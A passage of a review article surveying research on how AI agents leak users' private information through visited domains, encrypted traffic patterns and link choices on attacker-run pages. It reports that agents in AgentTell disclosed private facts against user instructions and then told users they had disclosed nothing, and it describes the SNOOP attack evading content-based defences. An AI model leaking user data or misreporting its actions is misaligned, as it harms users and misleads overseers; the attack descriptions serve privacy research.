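The "over 73%" in the abstract corresponds to the first two scores in the first row, which is close to the best case. The same attack did much worse on another collection and with the other two agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use. The lower scores with those agents are more likely to come from narrower browsing, which gives the attacker fewer clues, than from lower-quality lists. List quality could partly explain AutoGen's scores, because its lists included the advertising and tracking servers that a real internet provider would see, whereas GPT Researcher's came from the program's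 own record of the pages it opened. But Browser-Use's lists came from a clean browser history, and its scores were as low as AutoGen's.

The attack takes little skill or money. With no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.67 for purpose and 0.63 for type of source, so most of its success came from its prior knowledge of websites. Fine-tuning a model on the pairs made the results worse in most cases, probably because there were so few pairs. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.68 for purpose and 0.48 for meaning. The best of the large models, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.57 for meaning. All the models tested date from August 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what an attacker could do now.

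### What a score of 0.77 means

Jeong and colleagues call the four scores OBELS, short for ontology-aware behavioural leakage scores. They designed them because comparing the wording of two prompts can miss a leak. Someone might ask an agent to compare the digital nomad visas of Italy and Spain, and the attacker might guess a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe. The two prompts share few words, but an agent would visit many of the same government sites to answer them.

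To calculate the scores, a language model first breaks each prompt into triplets of an intent, a type of source and an entity. The visa prompt might become (compare, visa process, Italy) and (compare, visa process, Spain). GPT-4 then matches the triplets of the original with those of the reconstruction and gives four ratings:

- Purpose (functional equivalence): whether both prompts have the same kind of goal, such as learning, comparing, planning or booking.
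- Type of source (domain-type equivalence): whether both need the same kind of service or information, such as health databases or travel agencies.
- Meaning (semantic equivalence): whether the entities are related in meaning, as "side effects of Prozac" and "adverse reactions to fluoxetine" are.
- Entities (entity granularity tolerance): whether the entities are compatible even if one is more specific, such as Italy against Rome and Venice.

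On this scale, 1 means completely equivalent, 0.8 very similar, 0.5 somewhat related and 0.2 weakly related, so a purpose score of 0.77 is an average rating just short of "very similar". It is not the percentage of words or facts the attacker recovered, or of prompts it got right. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two antidepressants for someone who is breastfeeding, and the attacker guesses "compare common treatments for depression". The guess would score close to 1 for purpose and type of source, but it would miss that there is a baby, which may be what the user most wanted to keep private. For secrets of this kind, the score for meaning (0.52) matters more than the score for purpose (0.77).

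The purpose score is also the easiest to get by guessing. People mostly ask research agents to explain or compare things, so an attacker who always guessed one of those two would often be right. The study didn't test an attacker without a list of sites, so it doesn't show how well guessing alone would score. The closest comparison is a test of agents that visit fewer sites. In part of that test, the attacker saw only 2% of the domains, or one or two names, and scored 0.35 for purpose, 0.41 for type of source and 0.28 for meaning. One or two names can help or mislead an attacker, so these scores don't measure guessing alone, but the gap between 0.35 and the purpose score of 0.77 is too large for guessing to explain.

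Jeong and colleagues also had a model rate the same reconstructions by asking it a single, stricter question: whether an agent given the reconstructed prompt would do essentially the same task as the user wanted. These ratings were much lower, averaging 0.42 overall, a little above the range that the instructions describe as only loosely connected, and 0.19 on the Dynamic Domain questions. The visa example is a good argument against comparing wording, but it does not explain these lower ratings, because the instructions told the model to ignore wording and be lenient. Together, the ratings suggest that the list usually reveals the subject and the kind of help someone wants, but much less often the exact question.

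### Do timing and full web addresses add anything?

The researchers then gave the attacker more information. In one test they added the time of each visit to the list of domains, and in another they replaced the domains with full web addresses. The last column is the stricter rating of whether the task was the same.

| What the attacker sees | Purpose | Type of source | Meaning | Entities | Same task |
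|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Domains and times | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Full web addresses | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Adding the times gave no consistent gain. Two ratings fell slightly, one stayed the same, and one rose slightly, as did the stricter rating. With only 20 prompts, differences this small can't be distinguished from chance. If individual ratings typically vary by 0.25, an average over 20 of them is uncertain by about 0.06.

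The times probably add little once the names are known because the gap between two visits depends largely on how fast a server replies and how long the model takes to read a page, and neither has much to do with the user's subject. But this was a weak test of timing. Jeong and colleagues wrote the times into the text that GPT-4o read and gave it five examples to learn from, whereas website fingerprinting attacks train a special classifier on many recordings of each site. A better attacker might have found something in the same data. The result also doesn't apply to an observer who must rely on timing and size without the names, which are a much stronger clue.

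Full web addresses improved every rating compared with domains alone, and the gain was largest where the domains had been weakest. Purpose rose by 0.04, meaning rose by 0.10, and the stricter rating went from 0.42 to 0.60. Full addresses help because they often contain the title of an article or the words of a search, while the domain of a health site shows only that someone is reading about health. With 60% of the addresses, the attacker still reached 0.59 on the stricter rating.

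TLS hides everything after the domain from an internet provider, which is valuable protection. It hides none of this from an employer whose proxy decrypts staff traffic for inspection, or from anyone who can read an agent's log of opened pages. Removing the page contents from such a log would still leave the full addresses, which reveal more than the domains alone.

### Guessing personal traits from a week of visits

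For the second attack, the observer collects the lists from many requests by the same user. An internet provider can do this easily because the requests all come from one customer's connection. Jeong and colleagues had no real users to study, so they used 50 invented people from a public persona dataset, each described by 32 traits. Sixteen traits are demographic, such as age, religion and income, five concern work, seven concern politics and personality, and four are habits and quirks.

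For each persona, the researchers picked five traits at random. GPT-4o, playing the persona, wrote three to five search requests for each of seven sessions, with instructions to reveal every chosen trait in at least one request. AutoGen carried out the requests. The attacker, this time Gemini 2.5 Pro, received three worked examples and then guessed as many of the 32 traits as it could from the domains alone. The researchers excluded the examples and personas outside the ages of 18 to 70, which left 35 personas for the test.

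In one worked example, the list includes the sites of a limousine trade association, a taxi software company, the US immigration service and the San Diego Democrats. The site names alone would suggest that the persona is a self-employed driver, a naturalised citizen and a Democrat, all of which are correct. He also comes from Bulgaria, but nothing in the list suggests this.

The attacker's guesses about each trait were scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker was best at guessing whether someone had health insurance (0.98), followed by veteran status (0.90), employment (0.88) and the language spoken at home (0.86). Scores were 0.73 to 0.77 for marital status, sex, race, religion and type of household, and 0.66 to 0.70 for political views, citizenship, education, children in the family, place of birth and income. Habits, mannerisms and quirks were the hardest to guess, with an average of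 0.46.

The best scores are the least convincing, because the study doesn't report how well an attacker could score by guessing without the domains. Most Americans have health insurance and few are veterans. If 2 of the 35 personas were veterans, about the share among American adults, an attacker who always answered "not a veteran" would score 0.94, higher than the attack's 0.90. The worked examples would also have encouraged that answer, since none of their three personas is a veteran. Jeong and colleagues describe the scores of 0.66 to 0.70 as well above random, but random guessing is a poor comparison when one answer is much more common than the others.

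The scoring adds to the problem by giving credit for near misses. An attacker who is off by 15 years on someone's age gets 0.5. If the personas' ages were spread evenly between 18 and 70, an attacker who always answered 44 would average 0.57. A $50,000 error in an income guess loses only a quarter of a point, so an average of 0.66 to 0.70 means the guesses were typically off by at least $60,000. For the five personality traits, an attacker who always answers "average" scores at least 0.5.

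This also affects how to read "up to 19 of 32 traits". The figure counts traits with a score above 0.7, and 19 was the highest number for any persona, while most had 12 to 14. An attacker who knew nothing about a person could guess that they were insured, employed, born in the US, free of disabilities, English-speaking at home and not a veteran. For many personas, those guesses alone would account for several of the 12 to 14.

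Comparing the five traits that GPT-4o wrote into the requests with the 27 that it did not gives better evidence of a real leak. The researchers chose the five at random, so neither group should have been easier to guess in advance. Average scores were usually above 0.7 for the chosen traits and generally lower for the others, though often still above 0.5. The attacker evidently learned something from the domains that it could not have guessed. However, the chosen traits were put into the requests deliberately, and real users may reveal theirs less often. The comparison is also imperfect because GPT-4o saw the whole persona as it wrote, so some of the other 27 traits probably slipped into the requests too.

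The averages for groups of traits are hard to reconcile with those for single traits. Thirteen of the 16 demographic traits scored at least 0.66, which would put the group's average above 0.5 even if the other three had scored zero, but the reported average is 0.45. One possible explanation is that the group averages count a trait as zero when the attacker made no guess, while the single-trait averages leave those cases out. If so, the attacker skipped many traits, and the high scores apply only to those it chose to guess.

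More sessions helped in every group:

| Traits | Three sessions | Seven sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Work | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Politics and personality | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Habits and quirks | 0.41 | 0.46 |

With three sessions, most personas had 6 to 10 traits above 0.7, compared with 12 to 14 after seven. Some of this increase comes from the design, because a chosen trait had to appear at least once in the seven sessions and three sessions could miss it completely. Real users have no such schedule, and some traits, such as an illness or a religion, may come up repeatedly while others never do. A home connection also carries the traffic of everyone who lives there, including their own browsing, so an internet provider would have to separate one person's agent traffic from the rest before it could build a profile like the ones in this test.

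## What packet timing, size and number reveal

When an agent runs on a company's servers, as OpenAI's Deep Research does, all the user's traffic goes to one destination, so the user's internet provider can't see which sites the agent visits. The provider sees only the timing, size and direction of encrypted packets. Researchers have tried to use these to work out which agent someone is using, what it is doing, what a conversation is about and what the user does for a living. Their attacks have been much better at recognising software than at learning about the person using it.

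### Why tool use leaves a pattern

TLS leaves the size and timing of packets visible. A chatbot that answers without tools sends its text in small pieces at a fairly even rate. When an agent waits for a slow tool, little data moves until the result arrives, and then a burst follows. Images, documents and program files also typically differ in size.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes such patterns recorded from GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. A GPT that drew diagrams first sent a description of the layout, called an outside service once and then stayed idle for a long time. Another, which searched for scientific papers, got a quick reply from its tool and immediately began a long summary. When a GPT made an image, it sent some text, paused and then sent a large burst of data.

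OpenAI's servers made all of these tool calls, so only the pauses and bursts the calls caused were visible on the connection between the browser and ChatGPT.

### From packets to an agent

AgentPrint, the attack that Zhang and colleagues built on these patterns, assumes an eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider who can tell when a conversation with ChatGPT begins. It works in three steps:

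1. The eavesdropper records the time, direction and size of every packet.
2. A program divides the recording into 1,800 slices of equal length. For each slice it counts the packets and adds up the bytes, separately for each direction. Every conversation, long or short, becomes a grid of 7,200 numbers.
3. A convolutional neural network, a kind of classifier often used on images, compares the grid with patterns it has learned from labelled recordings.

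To make the labelled recordings, the researchers chose the 50 most popular GPTs that used tools. They asked each GPT to describe its functions and suggest prompts that would trigger them, then corrected the prompts by hand to get 150 per GPT. They ran the conversations through an automated browser in Singapore, which produced 7,311 usable recordings.

The classifier distinguished five behaviours with 94.1% accuracy: calling an outside service, analysing a document, making an image, sending the user to another site and replying in plain text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but the behaviours were not equally common, so always guessing the most common one would do better. Most mistakes involved plain-text replies and links to other sites.

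The study reports an F1 score for the harder task of naming the agent. F1 combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of cases found) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among 50 agents would score about 0.02.

| Traffic the eavesdropper sees | Only the 50 agents in use | Other agents also in use |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
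| All of the browser's traffic during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The score in the second row, 0.866, is higher mainly because some GPTs give users links to particular outside sites. The automated browser followed half of these links, and the visits helped to identify the GPT. The higher score therefore includes some ordinary website fingerprinting, so 0.824 better measures what the agent's own connection reveals.

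The open-world scores in the last column come from an easy test, since only about one recording in 18 was of an agent outside the 50. In real use, roughly seven in ten conversations were with other agents, since the 50 had about 48 million by August 2024 and all GPTs together had more than 172 million by October. Zhang and colleagues also split a single collection of recordings at random into training and test data, so their scores don't measure how quickly the fingerprints would go out of date, which was a serious problem for attacks on websites.

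The researchers made the attacker's task easier by using prompts designed to trigger tool use and by discarding plain-text replies shorter than 500 characters. But they also made it harder by giving similar agents identical prompts and by mostly using single questions, which reveal less than a long conversation.

### From an agent to an occupation

The last step of AgentPrint infers a user's occupation from the agents the user prefers, and it uses no packets at all. It relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks down 923 occupations into work activities. A language model judged which of these activities each agent could help with. The similarity between an agent a and an occupation o is the overlap between their sets of activities, Dₐ and Dₒ:

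similarity = 2|Dₐ ∩ Dₒ| / (|Dₐ| + |Dₒ|)

This is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. From these similarities, the attack calculates how strongly each agent points to each of 12 groups of occupations, such as managers or medical workers (the results list only 11). It then adds up these values, R, over the user's agents:

score of group c = Σ α(1 − α)ⁱ⁻¹ R(aᵢ, c)

Here aᵢ is the user's i-th most used agent, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. With α = 0.5, the first agent would have a weight of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The attacker guesses the groups with the highest scores.

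Zhang and colleagues tried this on 3,306 simulated users and 49 real people. For each simulated user, one language model imagined a working day in a given occupation and another picked the five most useful agents. The real people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, chose the agents they would probably use at work from a list of 55 and ranked their top five. The researchers did not record these people's traffic or check which agents they actually used. To simulate mistakes in the earlier step of identifying agents, they randomly altered the rankings at the error rate they had measured for that step.

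The correct group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of the simulated users and 69.1% of the participants. Three random guesses out of 12 groups would include the correct one 25% of the time. Some groups are much larger than others, though, so the prior guesses below name the largest groups each time.

| | First guess right | Right within two | Right within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, attack | 41.2% | 63.4% | 73.9% |
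| Simulated users, prior guess | 21.2% | 39.2% | 51.7% |
| Participants, attack | 46.3% | 60.1% | 69.1% |
| Participants, prior guess | 26.5% | 51.0% | 67.3% |

Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. An observer who named those three groups for everyone would have been right for 67.3%, less than one participant short of the attack's result. The attack's first guesses are better evidence of a leak, because about 23 were right, compared with 13 for an observer who always answered "manager". These comparisons slightly overstate how well a real observer could guess without the attack, because they use the exact make-up of each sample, which the observer would have to estimate.

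The advantage for simulated users is less convincing than it looks. Language models chose the agents that suited each job, and the attack also used a language model to judge which agents suit which work, so we should expect some agreement. The 73.9% also covers only occupations in which language models can help with much of the work; across all 923 occupations, the top-three figure fell to 58.9%.

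### Topics and text from a model's replies

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services send tokens as they are generated, with one or a few in each packet. The size of a packet therefore depends on the length of its tokens, and the gaps between packets depend on the model's speed. An eavesdropper can try to infer the conversation from these sizes and gaps.

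In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well packet size and timing reveal whether a conversation is about a particular topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% when they find every target conversation without a false alarm. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

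Real eavesdroppers would be looking for something much rarer. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. They concluded that for 17 models an attacker could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. Their data are too limited to establish this. Even if they had used all 11,716 background questions for testing and had seen no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 background conversations would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms, compared with 0.05 to 0.2 correct ones, so only 2% to 7% of alarms would be correct.

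The background questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. They covered topics as varied as rainbows and coding courses, so few would have produced an answer like the one to a short question about criminal law. A classifier might confuse questions about money laundering with questions about tax evasion much more often.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover the text itself of conversations in medical and legal applications. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and has collected conversations along with the traffic each one produced. A classifier first predicts the topic of the victim's conversation, with about 90% accuracy. The attacker then retrieves the collected conversations on that topic whose traffic is most similar to the victim's, and a language model writes a reply that fits both these examples and the observed lengths. A second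 model generates a likely prompt for this reply and revises it over several rounds.

NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. For the medical application, the average was 65% for replies and 80% for prompts, and for the legal application it was 80% for replies and 55% for prompts. These percentages measure similarity in characters, phrases and meaning, not the share of words recovered exactly. An attempt counted as a success if it reached at least 50% similarity in meaning, which is easier when many prompts look alike. The medical prompts were questionnaires, so a typical questionnaire on the right topic would probably have a lot in common with the victim's even if the attacker had the patient's main complaint wrong.

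Both attacks target the connection between a user and a language model, and neither was tested on an agent. That connection still matters for an agent that runs on the user's machine, because the model's replies contain its tool calls, and the agent sends each tool's result back to the model over the same connection. An eavesdropper could therefore observe the size and timing of a tool query without seeing the tool's own traffic. It is unknown whether the text of a query can be recovered this way. A tool call is short and has a fixed format, so it gives an eavesdropper less to analyse than a long answer but also fewer possibilities to choose from.

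### Agents that run on the user's machine

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, tested how much AI agents' traffic reveals. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 20 tasks, and masked the addresses so that the classifiers could not rely on destinations. The tasks were of five types: writing code and other technical work, answering general questions, weighing scientific evidence, operating applications and carrying out cyberattacks.

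The best of 13 existing methods identified the type of task correctly in 72.7% of runs, and the worst in 43.1%. Always guessing the most common type, general questions, would be right about a third of the time. The methods often confused general questions with scientific evidence tasks because an agent searches, reads and writes an answer in both cases. Across all 13, they labelled 35% of the evidence runs as general questions.

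Eight of the methods did better by an average of 5.6 percentage points when they saw only the agent's traffic with the model. Without that traffic, they did 4.3 points worse but could still identify the type of task in 39% to 63% of runs. Some tool use looks like traffic with the model. Claude Code, for example, leaves web searches to the model's servers, so an eavesdropper sees no separate search query. But it fetches web pages itself, which adds address lookups and downloads to the traffic.

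Single steps were harder to recognise. The same eight methods sorted steps into 47 kinds, such as searching or writing code, with an accuracy of 35.5% to 46.2%. Always answering "search" would have been right for 25% of the test steps. The ten most common kinds made up 72% of the steps but over 91% of the correct answers. Li and colleagues took the boundaries between steps from the agents' own logs, but an eavesdropper would have to work them out.

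Traffic was especially poor at revealing purpose when two tasks required the same actions. Four methods detected nearly all the runs in which an agent attacked a website, which involves unusual traffic such as scanning, but missed every run in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to break out of a closed test environment. Writing a malicious program produces much the same traffic as writing any other program. All 13 methods could still achieve over 90% accuracy because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless.

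### Timing and size compared

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how much each signal contributes. They sent 60 prompts of six kinds, including summaries, code and mathematics, to ten open models, 100 times each. They then trained classifiers to recognise the model or the kind of prompt. Prompts differed so much in length that the size of the request alone identified the kind 52% of the time. The right-hand column below therefore uses only the replies.

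| Signal | Which of ten models | Which of six kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 95.7% | 67.4% |
| Packet sizes only | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| Timing only | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Packets or bytes per second only | 47.8% | 42.2% |
| Order only | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| Total volume only | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| Random guess | 10% | 16.7% |

Timing was the strongest single signal for identifying the kind of prompt, but a weaker one for identifying the model. It clearly carries information when the observer has no site names, but it did not consistently help when added to the lists of domains that Jeong and colleagues gave their attacker. Leaving out timing reduced accuracy for the kind of prompt by only 7 points, because packet sizes provide much of the same information.

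The best signal for recognising models was the burst, an unbroken run of packets in one direction. Burst features alone reached 94.2%, and the number of bytes per burst carried an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten models. Part of this signal had little to do with how the models write, because the smallest burst in a reply was nearly constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. A fixed field in each message, such as the model's name, would have this effect.

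Pouryousef and colleagues also studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, from contract analysis to debugging. The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and their model. Using all features, the classifier identified the kind of task in 85% to 86% of runs. Without any measure of size, it was right in 54% to 59%, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the traffic would still reveal something about the task if every message had the same length. With the traffic of only one agent in the team, the classifier was right in 66.5% to 78% of runs.

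The result depended on how the team was organised. A classifier trained on teams with a central planner did much worse on teams whose members talked to each other directly, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. An outsider who does not know how a company has set up its agents would face this problem.

### Identifying the software and learning about the person

In their main result, Pouryousef and colleagues told the ten models apart with 97.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.5% with five models and 92% with 20. The 95.7% in the table above comes from a test with only one recording per model and prompt. In a related test, adding fixed instructions before and after the prompts changed the replies and reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. None of these figures measures how much an observer learns about a user, and knowing which model someone uses usually reveals little about them.

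A program's behaviour is not always enough to identify it as an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an ordinary program may behave exactly like one. In its small test on a Windows computer, two rules based on processes and connections wrongly flagged every such program, while a detector that also checked whether the remote service was an AI provider flagged none. An eavesdropper who knows the traffic's destination has this information too, and AgentPrint assumes that the eavesdropper knows it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise combines signals from several layers to identify web agents.

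Standard security monitoring may not notice agents. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) found that two common monitoring tools raised no meaningful alarm over simulated MCP traffic. However, one of them also gave simulated malware a score of zero because the test produced too few connections.

In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), a language model browsed real websites as 15 different personas, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the encrypted packets. It was 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate when it used features from another classifier, trained only to recognise websites, than when it used random features. Traffic can therefore reflect browsing style as well as choice of site. But the personas were instructions to a language model, which may follow them more consistently than a person follows habits.

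Knowing which specialised agent someone uses may be enough to reveal sensitive information about them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge, from the names and descriptions of 12,432 popular GPTs, what using each one would reveal about a person. It judged that 3,184 pointed to a specific occupation, 159 to a religious belief, 110 to a state of health and 25 to a political orientation. Nobody checked these judgements against real users.

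False alarms matter most for the most sensitive agents, because those agents are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is with a GPT for a particular illness, and a classifier recognises 87% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only 8% of its alarms would be correct. Repeated alarms for the same customer might add little evidence, because a harmless agent with similar traffic could set off the same false alarm every time the customer used it.

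## Which signals a website can read from an agent's clicks

A website can read an agent's requests directly, without decoding encrypted packets, and it decides which links the agent can choose from. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares six signals that a website operator can read from these requests: whether the agent sends a request, which link it chooses, how many requests it sends, their order, their timing, and how much data it fetches. The choice of link revealed the most about what the agent was looking for, and, when a signal arrived at all, timing revealed the least.

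### Why a choice of link reveals a need

In Liang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent splits the question into parts. While reading about the immune response, it follows a link to a page run by an observer. The page offers one reference on clinical outcomes and one on biological mechanisms, and the agent opens the one on mechanisms. The site then offers references on immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent opens the one on immune response.

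Each request contains only a short code for the link, which is the same whoever opens it. Nothing from the user's question leaves the machine, so a filter that searches outgoing text for secrets finds nothing. But the website's operator knows what each code stands for and can infer what the agent wanted, because the agent picks links that fit the task the user gave it. Liang and colleagues found that the user's request influenced these choices in all four agents they examined, including OpenAI's Codex.

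### Six signals compared

For the comparison, a page offered four references on clearly different topics, one of which matched what the agent needed. The operator had to identify that reference from the requests alone. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Signal | Trials with a readable signal | Correct when readable | Bits when readable | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which link (choice) | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 | 1.55 |
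| Whether a request comes (presence) | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| Number of requests | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Order | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Size | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Timing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The two columns of bits come from the mutual information formula in the first section. The calculation assumes that the four references were equally likely to be the right one, which makes the maximum 2 bits, and that wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other three. For the last column, it also assumes that a missing signal reveals nothing. Size reveals more than timing when there is a signal to read, but less over all trials, because it works only if the agent fetches part of a file. If an agent always downloads the whole file, the size is the same whatever it needs.

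For some signals, errors were probably spread unevenly, since an operator who misreads a delay or a count is more likely to be off by one step than by three. If each wrong guess left only one other candidate, timing would carry 1.02 bits instead of 0.37.

The other signals are less reliable, partly because caching can hide repeated requests from the website, which makes the count unreliable, and agents that fetch several pages at once scramble the order. Delays also depend on the network and the model's speed. Presence is more robust, but a single yes or no distinguishes only two options, so the operator needed two rounds to cover four.

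All six tests used the influenza question, and Liang and colleagues don't report the number of trials. The difference between choice and presence could therefore be due to chance, though the 35-point gap between choice and timing is unlikely to be.

A more serious limit is that instructions on the page told the agent to express its need through signals such as the number or timing of its requests, and the trials measured how well it complied. On an ordinary page, an agent has no reason to time its requests according to its user's interests. The table therefore shows how well each signal can carry a message when the agent cooperates, not how much agents reveal in normal use. Choice comes closest to normal behaviour, because the agent only had to open the link it needed.

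Timing is more useful for recognising the agent itself. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, a classifier that combined request timing with connection details and browser behaviour separated six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers without error. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found in *FP-Agent* that typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguish seven browsing agents from people and from one another. Some agents, for instance, paste text instead of typing it, or click a button without moving the mouse across the page.

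### Choices on ordinary pages

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents reveal on pages that contain no request for information. In each of 100 tasks, an agent learned a private fact on one test website and then ran an errand on another. The second site offered options that matched different possible facts, and at least one general option that revealed nothing. In one task, the agent looked up the user's role in a trade union and then registered the user for a community event, either through the union or without an organisation. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details.

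Across six models, agents chose the option that matched the user's private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the user's fact was different, they chose that same option only 1.2% of the time, so a preference for certain options does not explain the result. They chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% when they had not visited the first site. An operator who inferred the matching fact from every specific choice would have been right at least 89% of the time.

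The agents often seemed unaware that a choice can disclose information. In 18.1% of sessions, they noted before reaching the second site that they must not share the fact, but they revealed it anyway in more than half of those sessions. After about a third of all leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

How much agents' clicks revealed depended heavily on the kind of secret. Shahriar and colleagues measured how much more often agents chose an option when they knew the secret than when they didn't. The difference was 73 to 96 percentage points for secrets such as the user's occupation or subscription plan, but under 3 points for the user's bank or health provider. The wording of the tasks may explain part of this. In the occupation tasks, the user asked for the resources most relevant to them, which conflicts with the privacy instruction. In the bank tasks, the agent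 only had to choose a payment method and place an order.

The 61.1% is therefore not an estimate for real websites, which are also more complicated than these simple test pages. But it shows that agents can leak information through their choices without any prompting from the page. On the live Amazon and eBay sites, *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) likewise found about five times as much oversharing through clicks, scrolling and filters as through typed text.

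### More options, less information

When Liang and colleagues increased the number of options on a page from four to 16, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 50%, which lowers the information revealed from 1.57 to 1.05 bits. In theory, a page with 16 equally likely options could reveal up to 4 bits, twice as much as a page with four.

The observer's accuracy was even lower when the options were similar in meaning. It was 62% with four such options and 13% with 16, only about twice the rate of random guessing. If several links would serve the agent equally well, its choice among them reveals little about the user.

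Narrowing the subject in stages worked better than offering every detail at once. For details four levels below a broad subject, a series of pages identified the right one 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single page. The series would have been right 77% of the time if every step had been as reliable as the first, so fine distinctions were evidently harder to infer than broad ones.

### From single choices to questions and profiles

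Liang and colleagues used such staged choices in an automated attack called SNOOP. It collects information across an agent's visits, and a language model then writes a question that fits the links the agent chose. They tested it on four agents, each running on three models. One set of tasks consisted of 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The other, TREC iKAT, contains 378 conversation turns involving 26 user personas, each with a list of personal facts.

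| | StackExchange questions | iKAT dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a readable series of choices | 94% | 83% |
| Concepts in the question (F1) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 70% | 65% |
| Facts about the user (F1) | not tested | 0.80 |

The F1 scores include only attempts that produced a readable series of choices. If failed attempts counted as zero, the concept scores would be about 0.84 and 0.66.

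SNOOP's concept score of 0.89 measures how closely its reconstructions matched the main concepts in each question, not the share of private information it recovered. The researchers reduced each question to at most five main concepts and gave half credit for a broader or narrower concept in place of the right one. In their example, a reconstruction gets diet, exercise, insulin resistance and blood sugar right but has "endocrine disease" instead of "type 2 diabetes". It scores 0.90, even though the diagnosis may be the only thing the user wanted to keep private.

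The type of question was harder to recover. SNOOP chose the right one of six types, such as explaining, comparing and recommending, about two-thirds of the time. Jeong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in lists of visited sites, with higher scores for purpose than for meaning. The scores are on different scales, but the contrast makes sense, because an agent chooses from a menu of topics by subject and not by what the user will do with the answer.

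Two control tests show that the information came from the choices. Using Codex with GPT-5.5, Liang and colleagues replaced each choice with a random one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The concept score fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on StackExchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on iKAT. When the attack had only general information about the subject area and no choices, it scored 0.13 and 0.12, respectively. The attack with the real choices therefore did much better than a prior guess, a comparison missing from Jeong and colleagues' study of personal traits.

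Results varied more between agents than between the models they ran on. On StackExchange, SNOOP averaged 0.97 for Codex and 0.85 to 0.87 for the other three agents. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents that summarise pages or delegate research to helpers may hide some of the fine-grained choices that direct tool calls expose. Concept scores also varied by subject. They were 0.93 for finance questions and 0.63 for technology questions, and in the dialogues they were 0.89 for health and 0.44 for household matters.

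These results also depend on how often an agent encounters the attacker's link. The researchers ran all the tests on a saved copy of about 42,000 web pages and added the link to 2,600 of them, chosen because agents had opened them early in trial runs. The 94% therefore measures how often the attack works when an agent comes across a modified page. A real attacker would have to place links on pages that many agents visit, and would see only the part of each user's research that passes through those pages. On average, SNOOP needed about six choices per question, so a single visit would reveal much less than the attack recovered in these tests.

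Users would have had little reason to notice the detour. In a test with Codex, the agent's answers covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, compared with 93% in normal runs, and were typically 1.3 times as long.

### Why content-based defences missed the leak

Liang and colleagues repeated the attack against four existing defences. Spotlighting marks text from the web as untrusted, and Firewalls cleans what tools return and trims what the agent sends. Task Shield blocks calls that do not serve the user's task, and Fides tracks confidential data and restricts where it may go. None lowered SNOOP's F1 scores by more than 0.03, or the share of attempts with a readable series of choices by more than 7 percentage points.

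The defences check for forbidden instructions, suspicious actions or secrets in transit, but a choice of link need not involve any of these. The link is relevant to the task, so the user would want the agent to open it, and the request contains no private text. When the modified pages contained explicit instructions to send private data, the same agents did so in only 0.38% of attempts, a figure that counts only complete, word-for-word copies.

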